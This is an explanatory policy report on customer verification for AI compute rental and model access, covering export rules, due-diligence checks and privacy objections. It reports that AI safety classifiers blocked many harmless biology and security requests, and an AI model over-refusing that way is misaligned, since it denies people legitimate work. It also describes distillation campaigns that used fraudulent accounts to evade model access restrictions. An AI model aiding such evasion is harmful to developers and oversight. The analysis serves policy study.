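Small customers can sign up with little information. Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, asks for a valid email address, a completed onboarding form and an approved payment method, such as a card or bank transfer. Customers must give accurate details and report changes within seven days. A card provides some indirect assurance of identity because a bank has normally identified the cardholder, but this doesn't help if the card is stolen. Nebius' *Acceptable Use Policy* allows it to suspend a customer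 without warning for giving a false name, address or phone number.

Providers also have to avoid customers on sanctions and export lists. Nebius's contract makes each customer certify that it is not on any such list and that no party on a sanctions list owns or controls it, directly or indirectly. The customer must also certify that it is not from a fully embargoed place, such as Iran or North Korea. China isn't one of those places, so a Shanghai company that isn't on any list could truthfully sign.

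A signature proves little by itself, and large providers commonly run names through screening software as well. Academic providers may rely more on trust. When researchers apply for a project, add members or create an account, NAISS (2026), Sweden's national academic supercomputing service, has them confirm that they are not on any sanctions list and that their work doesn't break export rules. This wouldn't stop a dishonest user, though a university normally knows who its researchers are.

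The next obstacle is the quota, a limit on how much a customer can use. Nebius sets each customer's quota according to how much they order and use. Hyperscalers also limit the number of AI chips available to new accounts. Quotas probably exist mainly to ration scarce chips and prevent unpaid bills, but because of them an unknown customer must also ask before using hundreds of chips.

Very large orders go through a sales team and usually end in a negotiated contract. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, for bare-metal servers, includes an acceptable-use policy, which lists things the customer must not do, and CoreWeave attached one to its contract with Meta. The provider can use the sales stage to ask an unfamiliar customer about funding, owners and plans before committing any chips, though the person asking usually wants to make the sale.

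### Four kinds of provider

Providers mostly make the direct customer responsible for everyone else who uses the chips. Google's cloud policy prohibits customers and resellers from letting their own end users misuse the service. Under CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021), the customer is responsible for violations by anyone who uses its account, with or without its permission. Nebius prohibits customers from passing its services on to third parties without written consent, which gives it a chance to question a would-be reseller. The provider does not learn the end user's name from any of these clauses.

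A colocation company has a reason to check its tenants even if it never handles an export. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to store, use or service a controlled item if they know that an export violation has occurred in connection with it. A colocation company that learns its tenant smuggled in its servers could therefore break the law by continuing to house them. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), written shortly before the remote access rule, advises developers of US data centers to check tenants as well as cloud customers.

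| | Hyperscaler | Neocloud | Colocation company | Reseller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it can check directly | Account holder or reseller | Account holder or reseller | Tenant | End customer, or another reseller |
| What a large order adds | Quota request, then sales review | Quota request, then a negotiated contract | Negotiation over power and space | A request to its own supplier for capacity |
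| Control over users further down | Contract terms that the customer must enforce | Contract terms, sometimes with a ban on resale | Usually only through the tenant | Direct, if it sells to the end user |
| What it can cut off | Account and chips | Account and chips | Power, network and entry to the building | Its customer's access |

### The warning signs that BIS published

BIS listed eleven warning signs, or "red flags", in BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It wrote them mainly for companies that export AI chips, whose customers include cloud companies. A cloud company may therefore have to answer these questions for its supplier, and it can put most of them to its own customers:

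- **Buying history.** The customer never received advanced chips before October 2022, when the US controls began, or its orders rose sharply afterwards.
- **Address.** The customer gives only a home address for a large order. The end user's address belongs to a law office, virtual office or shipping company. The customer shares an address, or nearly does, with a party on a US restricted list. The purchaser is in a country that needs a licence.
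- **Headquarters.** The final delivery address is unknown, or the seller can't establish whether the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country.
- **Business.** The company has almost no online presence, or its English website differs suspiciously from the one in another language. The recipient is a business with no obvious need for AI chips, such as a freight forwarder.
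- **Data center.** The site can't confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space for the servers.
- **Cloud users.** A cloud provider can't confirm that its users do not have their headquarters in China.

A customer's buying history has become almost useless as a warning sign on its own. Most neoclouds bought few or no advanced chips before October 2022 and many since, so an honest company and a smuggler's front could look the same. Questions about power and cooling are more useful because a front company can't easily fake a substation. BIS recommends getting a written statement from the data center that the end user is allowed to operate there and that the building can run the servers, then confirming it with a site visit or an independent auditor.

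BIS also recommends checking when the customer was incorporated, who owns it and whether the order fits its business. It advises sellers to explain the export rules and get a signed certificate naming the end user and the intended use. BIS wants extra scrutiny of data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of AI servers. Ten megawatts can power about 8,000 H100s, but 759 H100s, which need just under one megawatt, are enough to exceed the remote access rule's threshold. A company that still uses the 10-megawatt figure from 2025 to decide which sites to examine will overlook many that the 2026 remote access rule covers.

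BIS treats a customer's unwillingness to certify as a possible red flag, but customers sometimes refuse for reasons other than concealment. Morgan Lewis points out, for example, that a customer in China may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that US export controls apply to it. The firm suggests that each side instead promise to supply the information the other needs for its own compliance.

#### What BIS has added since

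In September 2025 BIS issued its Affiliates Rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. If an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of a company but can't find out how much, it must resolve the question or get a licence, according to WilmerHale's *Beware of Affiliates* (2025). BIS also called it a red flag when a listed party holds a significant minority stake in a company or shares board members with it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Warns Industry About Added Compliance Obligations for New 50% Rule* (2025).

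BIS suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through 10 January 2027. A company signing a one-year rental contract in December 2026 should probably ask about such stakes anyway, since the rule could return within weeks.

Since January 2026, the licence policy for China has required exporters seeking the more favourable review for chips such as the H200 to give the Bureau of Industry and Security a list of remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus or Venezuela, or who have an ultimate parent there. The exporter would have to get those names from the company that will run the chips.

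In May 2026 BIS confirmed its headquarters test for chip sales. In *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) advised exporters and resellers to investigate customers' corporate structure thoroughly. They noted that BIS had not defined "bona fide operators", the data-center operators that could keep using their existing chips.

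### How the remote access rule changes the ownership check

Under its 2025 guidance, BIS already wanted cloud companies to know where their users were headquartered, but its legal concern was limited to AI training that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS could put a foreign cloud company on the Entity List for such work even if the company had broken no rule.

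Under the remote access rule, the location of a customer's headquarters is decisive for large rentals, unless the customer is running a commercial recommender system. The rule also requires data centers to investigate what the Bureau of Industry and Security calls "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in Macau or Country Group D:5, with no minimum percentage. Under the 25 percent test in the 2024 proposal, a provider could have ignored a Chinese investor that owned 20 percent and had no substantial control. Now the provider has to look into that investor. A 20 percent stake does not by itself create a licence requirement, but investigating it may reveal a hidden parent company or managers who actually work in China.

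A customer's own statement about its ownership is often not enough. Morgan Lewis warns that standard contract clauses and self-certifications can't overcome other signs of a violation, because export law defines "knowledge" broadly. The firm recommends a written procedure for judging when a violation is highly probable, so that staff treat similar customers alike. In July 2025 Cadence, a chip-design software company, agreed to a $140 million penalty after supplying a Chinese military university that used another name. The case was based on what Cadence had reason to know, and Morgan Lewis calls it the first of its kind.

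Companies also have to keep checking customers after sign-up. Even before the new rule, Baker McKenzie advised data center operators in *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* to reconsider their export duties whenever they took on clients or added capacity.

### A Singapore company asks for 1,000 chips

Suppose a software company in Singapore asks to rent 1,000 H100s in Osaka from a Japanese neocloud for six months to train a customer-service model. A technology company in Shenzhen owns 20 percent of the software company.

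The order is above the licensing threshold, so the neocloud needs a licence if the customer is a restricted company or is acting for one. The separate licence for shipping chips to Singapore is irrelevant, because the chips are in Japan. A careful provider might work through these questions:

| Question | Documents | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a real business? | Company registry extract, business licence, accounts, office lease | The office is only a mailing address, or the accounts show no business |
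| Is anyone involved on a restricted list? | Full names of the company, directors and shareholders | The provider can't rule out a match |
| Who owns and controls it? | Share register, shareholder agreement, ownership chart | A shareholder is untraceable, or a Chinese company has control |
| Where do its managers work? | Employment records, board minutes | The senior managers are in China |
| Who is paying? | Bank details, funding records | The Shenzhen investor is paying for the chips |
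| Who will use the chips and keep the model? | Project plan, customer contracts, list of users | The investor will receive the model, or the company won't name its users |

The registry shows that the company was formed in 2024. BIS would want the provider to notice that this is after October 2022, but many AI companies are equally young. The company has an office, customers and staff in Singapore, and no names match a screening list.

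The share register, however, shows that the founders own 45 percent, the Shenzhen company 20 percent and a Cayman Islands fund the other 35 percent. The provider should pause the sale until it knows who controls the fund. If an independent manager in Singapore runs it for a mix of investors, the sale can probably continue. If the Shenzhen company controls it, that company has 55 percent in all and is very likely the ultimate parent. The provider would then need a licence, even though the customer truthfully said that its own headquarters was in Singapore.

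Suppose the fund is independent. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the order costs about $8.8 million, but the company has raised only $5 million and earns little. Its finance director says the Shenzhen investor will cover the difference in return for a copy of the model. The provider should stop again, because even if the customer isn't a restricted company, the rule also covers computing supplied "for" one. A bank transfer from Singapore wouldn't resolve the concern, since the investor could send the money there first.

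The provider could apply for a licence, decline the order or ask the parties to change the deal. Offering 700 chips would keep the provider under the threshold if it had no other restricted customers, but it still wouldn't know who the real customer was. If the company instead paid from its own revenue and kept the model, the provider would have a reasonable case for going ahead without a licence.

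The contract should then require the company to report any change in ownership and ask the provider before letting anyone else use the chips. It should also let the provider demand documents and suspend service. If most logins later come from Shenzhen, or the company asks for another 1,000 chips, the provider should repeat the checks. It should keep a record of why it was satisfied each time, in case BIS asks what it knew.

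It is uncertain how much of this BIS will insist on. The rule has been in force for little more than two weeks, and no enforcement case has yet tested what counts as "robust" due diligence.

### Monitoring and suspension

After sign-up, providers look mainly for abuse that harms them or other customers, such as network attacks and unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. Nebius monitors its services for malicious use but accepts no duty to monitor customers' content. It examines content after a complaint from someone affected or an order from a court or other authority.

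Nebius's policy lets it copy the working memory of a customer's virtual machines (a memory dump) when it finds a violation. The copy could include parts of a model or its training data. So providers' usual promise not to look inside a customer's work can have exceptions, at least for virtual machines. A memory dump would reveal much less if the customer used confidential computing, because the copied data would be encrypted.

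Providers can also ask customers for information directly. Western Cloud Data, which runs Amazon's Ningxia cloud region in China, can request materials related to a customer's content, including copies of some of the customer's applications, to verify that the customer is following the agreement.

#### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Microsoft's best-known enforcement case began in August 2025, when the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

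Smith said Microsoft had not accessed the ministry's content. The reviewers used Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents and staff messages. They found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

Microsoft had also relied on interviews and documents in an earlier review, published in May, and had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms. The journalists' more specific allegations seem to have changed the outcome, because Microsoft then knew which service and location to examine. Billing records can support an accusation like this one, but a provider is unlikely to discover such abuse from an unexplained rise in storage. Microsoft also acted late; the Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the newspaper's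 first article.

#### Other cases

Outsiders also prompted Amazon Web Services to shut down accounts linked to NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, in July 2021. Amnesty International had published technical evidence that NSO was using Amazon's services to deliver its spyware. Amazon said it acted quickly once it learned of the activity, but it didn't explain what it had inspected.

In January 2021, shortly after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon suspended the social network Parler, citing 98 posts that it said encouraged violence. The posts were public, so Amazon could read them without opening private files, but an AI training run leaves no comparable public evidence.

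Chip-smuggling cases tend to depend on what buyers told their suppliers. In early 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud in a case involving Nvidia chips, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who would use the machines, according to WorldECR's *US issues guidance on advanced chip diversion amid crackdown on third-country shipments* (2025). A signed end-user statement alone would have given a supplier little protection against such a lie, which is why BIS recommends visiting the data center.

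#### Appeals

A suspended customer may have little recourse. Nebius's acceptable-use policy has no appeal procedure and allows suspension without notice for many violations. The redress in the 2024 US proposal was for legitimate customers who failed an identity check, not for customers suspended for misuse.

Parler sued, arguing that Amazon owed it 30 days' notice. Eleven days after the suspension, a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, finding that the contract probably allowed Amazon to suspend it immediately. A court could also refuse to restore service to a customer that lost 1,000 chips in the middle of a training run. Even if that customer eventually won, the ruling might come after its six-month reservation had ended.

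## How do AI developers verify users and restrict access by region?

A company that rents out chips can usually only serve a customer or cut it off. A developer that runs a model for its customers can also refuse individual requests without cutting off the customer, because every request passes through its systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when a safety classifier (a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers) flags a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to a less capable model.

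How long a developer keeps customer data depends on the contract. Some business customers have "zero data retention", which means the developer doesn't store their prompts and answers. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but staff can't search a month of past requests for a pattern.

### Countries and owners

Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* lists the countries the company serves. In April 2026, the list included Taiwan and Vietnam but not mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bind business customers and their users to its policy on supported regions.

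Google has a similar list for AI Studio, its tool for software developers, and for the Gemini API. Users must also be at least 18. Google suggests that people in unlisted countries try Gemini through Vertex AI, its business cloud platform, so a country's absence from the list doesn't necessarily mean that Google won't serve it. OpenAI accepts identity documents only from countries and territories it supports.

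A company in an unsupported region can get around restrictions by signing up through a subsidiary elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic barred organisations, wherever they operate, that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reported that Anthropic was concerned such subsidiaries could use its technology for military purposes. A lawyer quoted by Dawn called the policy the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company and expected its commercial effect to be modest.

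This test can produce a different result from the headquarters test in the remote access rule. Suppose five unrelated Chinese companies each own 11 percent of a software company managed from Singapore. Because the company has no Chinese parent, a provider could probably rent it 1,000 H100s in Japan without a licence. But Anthropic would apparently have to turn it away, because the five stakes add up to 55 percent. Neither test clearly covers a start-up owned by Chinese citizens who live in Singapore.

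It is unclear how Anthropic finds out who owns a customer. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks a business for its legal name, address and registration number but doesn't mention its owners. The commercial terms require customers to answer reasonable requests for information about their identity and use, but unless Anthropic makes such a request, a company with an offshore parent might well pass verification.

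### Identity and business checks

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic verifies every customer's identity. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* explains that the company may require business verification, identity verification or both before a customer can use certain models or features. For a business, OpenAI may compare the submission with official registration or tax records and screen it for risk. An individual must show an original government ID and may have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to collect verified accounts in bulk.

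Anthropic asks for much the same documents in "a few use cases". An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the ID images, and Anthropic can look at them when needed, such as to review an appeal.

These checks are of limited use for enforcing a rule based on nationality. When the Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic cut off all users because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls. Checking everyone's ID would not fully solve the problem, because Anthropic accepts driving licences, which generally don't prove citizenship.

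### Extra access for cybersecurity and biology

Security researchers need to do things that look like attacks, such as showing that a software flaw is exploitable. By April 2026 OpenAI was moving from restricting what its models could do to verifying who used them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic now has a similar scheme with three levels, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. OpenAI has two, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives selected defenders early access to advanced models.

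| Programme | Who can use it | Main checks | What it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Photo ID, business details for organisations, a description of the work | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations; up to 75 users | Also evidence of security work and background checks on staff | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
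| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations; up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | For individuals, ID, a paid plan and a physical security key | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Review of the organisation | Fewer refusals from Astra; GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with further approval |
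| Google, Fairwind | Governments, healthcare providers, telecoms companies and other priority defenders | Acceptance as a trusted partner | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, with a tool that fixes vulnerabilities |

An identity document shows who an applicant is but not whether they do legitimate security work. For Red Team Access, Anthropic therefore looks for a track record, such as a testing firm's accreditation or public credit for finding a vulnerability. It relies more on trust when assessing applicants' internal security, as organisations attest to their own controls.

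Anthropic has opened its strongest cyber models to many more people this way. In June, only a small number of partners had access to Mythos 5. Since October, individual researchers with a paid plan have been able to apply for Defense Access, which includes the newer Mythos models, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Users normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse.

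Helton, a security researcher whose work Anthropic's safeguards had blocked, compared the programme to bank KYC in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. In this comparison, the ID check corresponds to a bank's customer identification, the classifiers to its monitoring for unusual activity, and the extra review for offensive work to its scrutiny of high-risk customers. The comparison is weakest for the classifiers, because a bank checks whether a payment is unusual for that particular customer, while a classifier that blocks a single request responds mostly to the request's content. A penetration tester who writes exploits every day may therefore trigger the classifier every day until Anthropic changes the settings for that tester's account.

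For biology, OpenAI has separate access schemes for its general models and for GPT-Rosalind, a family of models specialised in life sciences. Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which covers the general models, applicants must show their identity, affiliation and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. The terms call for a named person to oversee insider risk, and customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

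OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access to the specialised models. The Discovery level is for everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments. The Research level gives access to stronger models, including GPT-6 Rosalind Research, after additional review. Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply since September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

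Anthropic was further behind in August 2026. Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the less capable Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists therefore couldn't use Fable 5 for much of their work. The company was setting up an access programme for life scientists with the US government and had enrolled the first participants.

### Campaigns to copy models

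Developers also use account checks to protect their models from competitors. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude (train their own models on its answers). Anthropic attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to these accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek.

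That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking across accounts for repetitive requests, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

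The three companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Outsiders can't examine the account data behind the accusations, and Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls against China. But other companies have reported similar activity. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Just Security also reports that three leading American developers disclosed such campaigns in February 2026.

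It is less clear where illegitimate copying begins, a question Fortune (2026) raised at the time. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic objects that these companies used false accounts and broke its terms, which forbid customers from using Claude to train competing models.

In response, Anthropic built new detection systems, shared information with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities, and began work to make Claude's answers less useful for copying. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters had used most. A strict limit of one verified person per account would have forced the copiers to find thousands of people or forged documents, but it would also have required ID from many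 ordinary customers.

Anthropic argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for chip controls, since copying on this scale still requires advanced chips. That is true, but copying also lets a developer reach a given level of ability with fewer chips. The campaigns are therefore better evidence that chip controls and account checks depend on each other to be effective than that chip controls are working.

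### Models sold through another company's cloud

Many customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which bill them, but Anthropic's restrictions can still apply. Anthropic's (2024) terms for Claude on Google's cloud limited customers to the countries Anthropic supported, and The Decoder reported that the 2025 ownership rule also covered customers using cloud services. Enforcement is harder because two companies share the work and each may see only part of the evidence. The copiers had accounts on Anthropic's own service and several cloud platforms.

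To join Anthropic's cyber programme, a cloud customer must open an Anthropic account, prove that it administers the cloud account and apply to Anthropic for approval. Customers on Google's Agent Platform must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to organisations with an exemption from its data-retention requirement. OpenAI doesn't offer GPT-Rosalind on Bedrock.

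Another gap arises when the customer builds a product for other people. Anthropic's commercial terms allow this, though they forbid unapproved resale. Someone who uses a travel company's chatbot may never deal with Anthropic, and the travel company may be the only one that knows who that person is.

The rules for the most sensitive access are stricter. A security firm with cyber access from Anthropic needs separate approval to use it for clients. In a managed service, the firm's staff must operate the model and give clients only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. In June 2026 OpenAI prohibited any use of its cyber access for outside customers.

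### Wrongly excluded users

Automated checks can reject honest people. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, on OpenAI's forum, CHENCHAOHSUN asked for help after a language mismatch in the document reader blocked verification. The reply was that OpenAI didn't support another attempt and its support staff couldn't reset the process. OpenAI now allows retries or appeals in some cases, but staff still can't override a result or explain a particular decision. Anthropic lets rejected applicants to its cyber programme reapply after seven days.

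OpenAI has also removed access by mistake. After fixing a technical fault in its verification process, it withdrew Daybreak Blue from the affected individuals and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. It apologised and accepted that it was at fault. These users kept their ordinary accounts, so the harm was smaller than losing a cluster during a training run. However, a security team may urgently need this access during an attack.

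Blocked requests probably affect far more people than failed ID checks. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to stop some requests that were likely harmless so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. In August 2026 it relaxed the biology safeguards and cut the number of questions passed to a weaker model by about 85 percent, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. The change was meant to let through everyday questions, such as how to interpret a lab result, so most of the earlier blocks had affected questions that Anthropic later considered safe enough to answer.

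### Voluntary rules and downloadable models

Sanctions and export law require some of these restrictions, but most are company policy. Anthropic can normally change its commercial terms with 30 days' notice. Its competitors don't have to adopt the same restrictions, so a customer that one developer rejects can try another. A developer has good commercial reasons to stop competitors from copying its model, but weaker ones to turn away a paying customer with a Chinese parent.

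None of these checks applies to a model that anyone can download, because its developer can't see the prompts, withdraw access or stop users from removing the safeguards. Moonshot, one of the companies accused of copying Claude, has released its Kimi K2 models for download. When Anthropic examined the behaviour that led to the June export order, it found that Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 would therefore have achieved very little for those tasks.

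The case for restricting access is stronger when no downloadable model is as capable. Anthropic said this was true of Mythos 5's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Even then, the advantage is likely to be temporary. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* justifies early access for this reason, describing it as a "vital adaptation window" in which defenders can secure their systems before attackers catch up.

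A user who downloads a large model may still rent chips to run it, but running one copy may require so few chips that the user would be far below the remote access rule's threshold.

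## What do the privacy, civil-liberties and trade-secret objections establish?

A customer who dislikes one AI developer's identity checks can go to another, but a federal rule would leave far less choice. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on cloud customers therefore drew objections from civil-liberties groups and the cloud industry. Not all the objectors opposed checks in principle. BSA (2024), a software industry group, thought customer checks could "play an important role" in tracking the most capable AI models if Commerce targeted them well. Microsoft had called for such checks in 2023 but asked Commerce to drop "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements", according to Friedman (2024).

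### Finding foreigners means checking everyone

The proposal was about foreign customers, but a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking everyone. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital-rights group, argued that Americans could therefore have to prove that they are US persons. A passport or green card proves this, but a driving licence doesn't, because foreign visitors can get one too. CDT expected many providers to keep copies of the documents to show auditors that they had checked.

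The draft doesn't require Americans to provide documents. i2Coalition wanted Commerce to go further and exempt products sold mainly to individuals and small businesses. For other products, a provider could treat a customer as American based on a US IP address, a US billing address or the customer's own statement. That would spare most Americans any inconvenience, but it would also let in a foreign attacker who connected through a US server.

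Checks on AI training avoid most of this problem because customers that rent thousands of chips are few and nearly always companies. A provider could check all of them, whatever their nationality, as SB 1047 would have required in California.

### Stored identities attract thieves

A provider that keeps identity records gives hackers a reason to attack it. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, pointed out that the Justice Department was then trying to keep bulk data on Americans away from foreign adversaries, while Commerce would have made companies collect more of it. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) adds that such collections attract government orders to hand over the data.

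CDT, CCIA and BSA didn't estimate how likely a theft was, and the draft required providers to protect the records. But deleting records sooner would reduce the risk of theft, and the proposed retention period was long. If someone rented a server for two days, the provider would have had to keep their details for another two years. BSA proposed a maximum of 90 days. CDT asked that providers promptly destroy the documents that Americans used to prove their status.

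CDT's idea could apply to foreigners too. The provider could record the date it checked a passport and then delete the scan, and investigators would still have the customer's name and payment details. BSA's limit would hinder investigators more, because they may not discover an attack until months after the attacker has closed the account.

### Journalists and dissidents

Some people have good reasons to hide who they are. i2Coalition warned that the checks would most hurt people living under repressive governments, who rely on private file storage, forums and services that hide where they are connecting from. Most of them would count as foreign customers, and a provider might have to turn away anyone it couldn't verify.

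The proposal's treatment of resellers makes this worse. A dissident who rented an American company's server through a local reseller would have to give that reseller a name and address, which the local police could order it to hand over. CCIA raised this risk and warned that other governments could copy the American rule to target dissidents, journalists and human rights workers.

Many of these users aren't anonymous now, since anyone who pays with their own card has already given the provider a name. The proposal would still remove much of the remaining anonymity.

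This objection is serious for checks on every server but has little force for checks on large AI customers. A banned newspaper can publish from an ordinary server with no AI chips, so a duty that started at 1,000 H100s would not cover it. BSA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (Voci 2024) both asked the Commerce Department to put the cybersecurity and AI requirements in separate rules.

### The Fourth Amendment

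The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and often requires police to get a warrant. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that this protection did not cover a bank's records of a customer's account. The case is a basis for the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a business. A cloud company's records of its customers' names, addresses and payments look much like bank records.

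The Court has since made exceptions for location data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that the government had carried out a search by obtaining a week of location records from a phone company. In June 2026, it reached the same conclusion in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) about data from Google, which had recorded a user's position about every two minutes. Police investigating a robbery had asked for data on every phone within a 150-metre radius during a one-hour period. Crocker and Lynch (2026), in *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People’s Location Data*, take the ruling to cover even short-term tracking of people's movements.

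The most vulnerable part of the 2024 proposal is therefore probably the log of each customer's IP addresses and visits. Over months, the log could show roughly where a person lived, worked and travelled. But an IP address is much less precise than a phone's location, so a court might treat the log as an ordinary business record. The privacy argument is weaker still for a company whose engineers log in to a cluster from their office.

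The provider also has rights. Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' details and show them to any police officer on demand, and a hotel owner who refused could go to jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court left the record-keeping duty in place but struck down the inspection requirement, because hotels had no chance to put their objections to a neutral decision-maker first.

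These cases have different implications for different duties:

- **A register of data centers.** The owner files its own name and the site's location. That reveals little, and the constitutional objection is weak.
- **A duty to keep customer files.** *Patel* suggests that this is lawful if the provider can challenge a demand for the files before facing a penalty. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general obtain them on request, so the state would have needed to allow such a challenge.
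- **A report on a training run.** The provider must send it without waiting for a demand, so it has no individual request to challenge. The closest precedent is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Court rejected banks' Fourth Amendment challenge to a duty to report large cash transactions. Two justices in the majority warned that much broader reporting would raise difficult questions. A report on a few enormous training runs is closer to what the Court allowed than a report on every foreign account would be.

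A foreign company with no presence in the United States may have little Fourth Amendment protection, but it has some protection under a statute.

### The Stored Communications Act

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 to protect emails and other records held by service providers, according to CRS's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022). The Act forbids providers from giving the government "a record or other information pertaining to a subscriber or customer" unless an exception applies. CDT points out that the Act covers companies offering computer storage or processing to the public, a description very close to the proposal's definition of IaaS.

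The government can still get the records, but it must use legal process. BSA compared the contents of the proposed training report with the Act's requirements.

| Information in the report | What the government would need |
|---|---|
| Name, address, telephone number, means of payment | Subpoena |
| IP addresses and times of access | Subpoena, according to BSA; possibly a court order, according to CDT |
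| Size and dates of the training run; training and security practices | Court order, or a warrant if the details reveal the content of communications |

The proposal has none of these steps and would simply require providers to report. The Act's emergency exception doesn't help, because it requires an imminent danger of death or serious injury. CDT also argues that the general powers in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act can't override such a specific prohibition. It cites an article by Robert Litt, a former general counsel to the Director of National Intelligence, and Richard Salgado, a former Justice Department official who later worked at Google. Voci, the US-China Business Council and the Global Network Initiative raised the same conflict, and the proposal doesn't explain how to resolve it.

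This is the strongest legal objection to the training report. Commerce might answer that the Act allows disclosure with the customer's consent, and require providers to include that consent in their contracts. But a court could doubt whether consent was genuine if no customer could rent chips without giving it. An exception passed by Congress would be safer.

The Act also conflicts with only some of the duties. CDT accepts that it doesn't prevent Commerce from making providers collect and keep records. It doesn't obviously cover a colocation company, which offers neither storage nor processing. It also doesn't stop a developer from reporting its own training, as BIS's separate proposal of September 2024 would have required. A data center register that listed only owners and locations wouldn't conflict with the Act, but one that named a cloud company's largest customers would raise the same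 problem as a provider's report on a customer's training.

### Trade secrets

A competitor who learned in June that a start-up's training run would finish in August could guess when the start-up would release its next model. The number of operations in the run would give some idea of how capable the model might be. The US-China Business Council thought customers were extremely unlikely to give their cloud providers the required details about models and training, because the information is "confidential and proprietary".

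The provider would have to ask the customer for many of these details, which is most awkward when the provider also builds models. For example, if SpaceX rented a cluster to a French developer, SpaceX would have to ask that competitor how it trains its models, when the training run would end and how it protects the weights.

Resellers have a similar problem. i2Coalition argued that a reseller's customer list is a closely guarded asset and that sharing it with the supplier would cause "significant commercial harm". This concern is somewhat overstated for ordinary identity checks, because the reseller would keep the records itself, but justified for training reports. A reseller in Frankfurt, for example, would have to name its biggest AI customer to a supplier that could offer that customer a better price directly.

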